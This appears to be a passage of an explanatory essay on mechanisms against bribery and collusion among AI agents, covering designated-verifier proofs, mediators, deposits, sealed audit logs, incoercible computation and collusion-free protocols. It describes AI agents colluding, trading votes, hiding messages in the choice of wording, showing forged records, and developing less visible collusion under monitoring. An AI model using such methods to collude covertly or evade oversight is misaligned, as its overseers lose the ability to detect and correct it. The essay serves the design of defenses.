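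But if the supplier breaks its promise, the purchasing agent cannot convince a court either. The company and the supplier could name an arbitrator in advance, as Gradient Institute recommends, but the arbitrator would need evidence of its own.

The supplier's agent should make a separate proof for the arbitrator and send it directly, rather than make one proof for both the arbitrator and the purchasing agent. Jakobsson and colleagues describe how to make a shared proof with a combined public key, but nobody can forge such a proof unless all the verifiers cooperate. If the rival trusted the arbitrator never to help with a forgery, it would know that the purchasing agent could not have forged the proof alone, and the proof would become a receipt. Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003), in *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures*, offer a suitable form for the separate proof, which nobody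 except the designated verifier can check without that verifier's help.

This design protects only against bribes to the agent that receives the proof. The supplier's agent can make a new proof and designate the rival as its verifier, so if the rival bribed it to offer nothing better than ninety days, it could easily show that it had obeyed. The supplier could guard against this by keeping its signing key on a machine that makes proofs only for its customers and their arbitrators, but the company cannot do this for the supplier.

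### When the verifier helps the briber

A purchasing agent that decides to help the rival after receiving the proof has little to offer. Jakobsson and colleagues note that the proof would not convince anyone else even if the verifier revealed all its secrets, because the verifier could have used them to forge the proof before revealing them.

An agent that makes its arrangements earlier could generate its key jointly with the rival, with each holding half. Neither could then forge a proof alone, so the rival would know that any proof addressed to that key was genuine. To prevent this, Jakobsson and colleagues propose that verifiers prove they know their whole key when they register it, while they can communicate only with the registrar. Attested hardware creates the same problem if it holds the agent's key and does not allow forgery. The proofs of complete knowledge described earlier are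 a similar remedy.

The paper sets aside two attacks as unrealistic. In the "suicide attack", the verifier gives its secrets to the attacker and destroys itself, so the attacker in effect becomes the verifier. In the "demon attack", the attacker locks the verifier up and dictates everything it computes. Both are more plausible against a software agent than against a person, because an operator can delete an agent or cut off its communications in seconds. The attacker would still need to be sure that no other copy of the agent existed, which is difficult to prove.

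Outsiders must also believe that the verifier might forge a proof. If everyone knows it never would, they can trust any proof it shows them. Jakobsson and colleagues therefore add a stronger version that encrypts the proof for the verifier. They assume that a verifier too honest to forge a proof would also refuse to decrypt one for others. An AI agent might need this version if its developer advertised that it never fabricated evidence. The encryption would not help if the agent considered it honest to sell a genuine proof.

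### Mediators, deposits and sealed records

Partners can also let a third party check their agreement. A *mediator* could receive the company's payment, test the supplier's repair and release the money if the repair works. Mediators did well in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, though the software in those experiments could see every move.

The mediator should report the outcome only to the two partners. Suppose it published whether each deal succeeded, and the rival bribed the supplier's agent to ruin this one. The deal would certainly fail if the agent obeyed, and might fail 10% of the time if it didn't. The distinguishing advantage would be 0.9, so if sabotage cost the agent 10, a bribe of about 11 would be enough. The joint result of only two agents hides very little about what each one did, unlike a result to which many agents contribute.

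A mediator that could carry out any agreement would also carry out bribes. The legal agent and the supplier's agent could instruct it to cast an approval vote and release the credit at the same time. The company can prevent this by giving the mediator access to repairs and payments but not to votes.

Some mediators don't need to check anything secret. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss mediators that forbid certain options, promise payments, make private recommendations or choose what information to reveal. In one example, two companies decide whether their negotiating agents will use ordinary language or a fixed format. If both use language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use the fixed format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. Each loses 2 if they choose differently. A mediator can promise to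 pay 8 to either company if it chooses language and the other doesn't. Language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay.

Free promises of this kind can only select an outcome that was already stable. In the disk-space game, sharing is not stable, because a player gains 1 by withholding, whatever the other player does. If withholding also forfeits a *deposit*, any deposit above 1 makes sharing the better choice. If the person who holds the deposits misjudges one case in ten, the deposit has to exceed 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25. The same formula gives the price of a bribe, because deposits and bribes depend on evidence in the same way. With a deposit, however, only the holder needs to see the evidence.

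Deposits can also fund rewards for agents that expose collusion. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for agents that control machines such as robots and vehicles. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and an agent that reports collusion earns a reward from the colluders' deposits. To make a report, it must stake a further sum, which it loses if the report is false. A *ring signature* shows that some member of the group made the report without revealing which one, even to the system's manager. In simulations and tests with physical machines, groups using the system performed about as well as groups without collusion. The system relies on the manager being honest.

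Liu and colleagues recognise that colluders could demand deposits from each other as proof of loyalty. Anonymous reporting makes it hard to identify the member that reported, but the colluders could arrange for everyone to lose their deposit if the manager punishes the group. Suppose collusion is worth 10 to each member and each has deposited 20. A member that reports the group gives up 30, so a reward of 15 would not make reporting worthwhile, even with perfect anonymity.

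A company could also keep a full record of its agents' dealings, encrypted so that only an auditor can read it. A separate logging program should encrypt the record, because an agent that did so would know the random number used and could prove what the record contained, as a voter who encrypts their own ballot can.

| Design | Who can check the act | What an outside briber can use | Main weakness |
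|---|---|---|---|
| Designated-verifier proof | The chosen partner | Nothing that the partner could not have forged | The prover can make another proof for the briber |
| Mediator | The mediator | Any result the mediator publishes | The mediator can sell what it knows |
| Deposit | Whoever decides on forfeits | Any forfeit that outsiders can see | Colluders can use deposits too |
| Sealed record | The auditor | Nothing, unless the auditor leaks it | The auditor can become a coercer |

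### The conflict with auditing

People who want to prevent collusion among AI agents often ask for more evidence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes that systems log every message between agents, every action and every use of memory. Overseers would watch these logs continuously and investigate some cases at random. Gradient Institute proposes that marketplaces require companies to share their monitoring data, because companies profit when their own agents collude and may not report it.

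Hidden votes make bribes harder to enforce, but they also make it harder to find out afterwards why an agent approved a bad contract. Evidence can also break up collusion. Many competition authorities offer *leniency*, meaning that the first member of a cartel to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for agents, in which the first to hand over its logs gets immunity. An agent that could prove nothing about its partners could not claim this immunity, so its partners would have less reason to fear betrayal.

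The same paper recommends hiding information from agents. Each would see a different part of what is happening, receive only delayed totals and deal with others under changing names, so that colluders could not tell whether their partners were keeping to the plan. Extensive logging would still be possible, as long as the logs go to an overseer and the agents cannot retrieve them. But hiding information and overseeing agents can still interfere with each other. Idowu and colleagues note that limits on communication might prevent agents from reporting collusion.

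The overseer then has the information a coercer wants. Suppose an auditor opens one voting record in twenty, and the record would show whether the agent had taken a bribe. If a bribe would leave the agent 10 better off, a penalty of 200 is just enough to deter it, since 200 × 0.05 = 10. Now suppose the auditor is corrupt and wants the agent to approve a contract it should refuse, and approving would leave the agent 10 worse off. A threat to do 200 of damage whenever the auditor opens a record and finds a refusal is also just enough. Opening more records would lower the required penalty and the required threat equally, so an auditor that can deter bribes more easily can also coerce more easily.

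Splitting the auditor's key among independent people reduces the danger, but the company can do more by choosing which records to create. A bribe usually involves an offer and a payment, and an auditor can look for both in the agents' messages to suppliers and the departments' accounts without seeing any votes. Full records make more sense for repairs and deliveries, where the company wants proof anyway. This approach misses some misconduct, such as a bribe that a supplier arranges and pays outside the company's systems.

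More monitoring may also change how agents collude. Gradient Institute warns against training agents to avoid the signals that reveal open collusion, because this would encourage the agents to develop less visible forms of it.

### Joint decisions that outsiders cannot verify

A group may want to protect all its members from an outsider who demands their records. *Incoercible Multiparty Computation* (Canetti and Gennaro, 1996) studies how several parties can calculate a joint result from private inputs so that a coercer cannot check what they later say about those inputs. Each party has a *faking procedure* that takes a false input and produces false random numbers which, together with that input, would have led to the same public messages.

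Suppose the seven agents vote this way and the result is five to two. The legal agent refused, but the supplier demands its complete records. The agent can produce false records that show it approved and that match every message the supplier intercepted. The result still limits what the agent can claim, because if all seven had refused, the supplier would know that any record of an approval was false.

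Canetti and Gennaro's protocol worked only if the coercer approached fewer than half of the parties, and did so only after the calculation had finished. *Towards Multiparty Computation Withstanding Coercion of All Parties* (Canetti and Poburinnaya, 2020) extended the protection to cases where the coercer approaches everyone. Its general protocol requires all the agents in a group to use the faking procedure, because if some reveal their true records, the others lose the guarantee.

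Canetti and Poburinnaya also give a protocol for two parties that still works if one of them tells the truth. At least one party's input must come from a small set of options, which would suit a choice between thirty and ninety days. Both protocols need a trusted setup and a form of program obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use. Neither would protect an agent if its hardware certified its true records or the coercer controlled it during the calculation.

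These methods separate the partners from everyone else, and they work equally well for partners with bad intentions. A cartel could use incoercible computation to set its prices and then show false records to investigators. Likewise, if the sales and engineering agents could use designated-verifier proofs to prove their votes to each other, they could trade approvals reliably while the company learned nothing. The company can refuse to let voters verify each other's votes, but it must also prevent them from communicating in other ways.

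### Keeping the partners apart

Methods for joint calculation usually assume that dishonest participants can talk to each other in secret. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) asked whether a protocol could prevent this. Their ideal is a game in which each player sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can communicate only with a trusted referee. A protocol is *collusion-free* if dishonest players can achieve no more with it than they could in the cages.

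A simple card game illustrates the problem. The first player privately sees three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. The three players then take turns guessing one card each, aloud. If the first player always guesses its own card correctly, its guess reveals nothing about the second card, so the second player will be right only half the time. If the first two players can communicate secretly, both can be right every time.

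Making all messages public isn't enough, because a player can use any freedom in how it writes a message to hide another one inside. An agent that can choose among 1,024 equally acceptable wordings can pass on ten yes-or-no answers in a single message. Secure protocols normally create this freedom, since encryption needs random numbers.

Lepinski and colleagues solve this by dividing the protocol into two phases. The players generate all their random numbers before the game starts, when they don't yet have any cards to tell each other about. At the end of this phase, they exchange sealed envelopes, which ensure that each player has secret keys no accomplice knows. Once the game begins, the rules and the earlier random numbers leave only one valid message for each move. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

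They prove that this works for any game with a limited number of moves in which every move is public, given standard cryptographic assumptions. They also prove that without each of these conditions, some games have no collusion-free protocol. Players need something like the envelopes because public messages alone are not enough. Games with unlimited moves can fail because colluders can use their moves, over many rounds, to reveal what the envelopes contained. Ordinary poker has a collusion-free protocol, but a version in which players reveal only how many cards they exchange, and not which ones, has none.

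Private moves cause trouble because others can see a player's encrypted move, so it can carry a message. The player can choose its move partly for the pattern the encryption will produce, and an accomplice can read that pattern.

The general protocol does not cover the voting panel, because a secret ballot is a private move. Receipt-freeness defeats the briber by hiding each agent's act, but the known method of preventing collusion requires everyone to see each act. A company that runs all seven agents itself could instead act as the trusted referee. It could run each agent on a separate machine connected only to the vote-counting program, and accept only "approve" or "refuse" from each agent. It would also have to block shared files and memory, and collect votes at fixed times so that no agent could signal by voting early or late. The company could not impose these conditions on a supplier's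 agent.

Even perfect isolation doesn't prevent players from planning before the game or talking afterwards. Agents that run on the same language model may not need to plan, because they are likely to choose the same strategy independently. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend using models with different designs and developers. They cite Keppo and colleagues, who found that language-model agents colluded less when they were more numerous and more varied.
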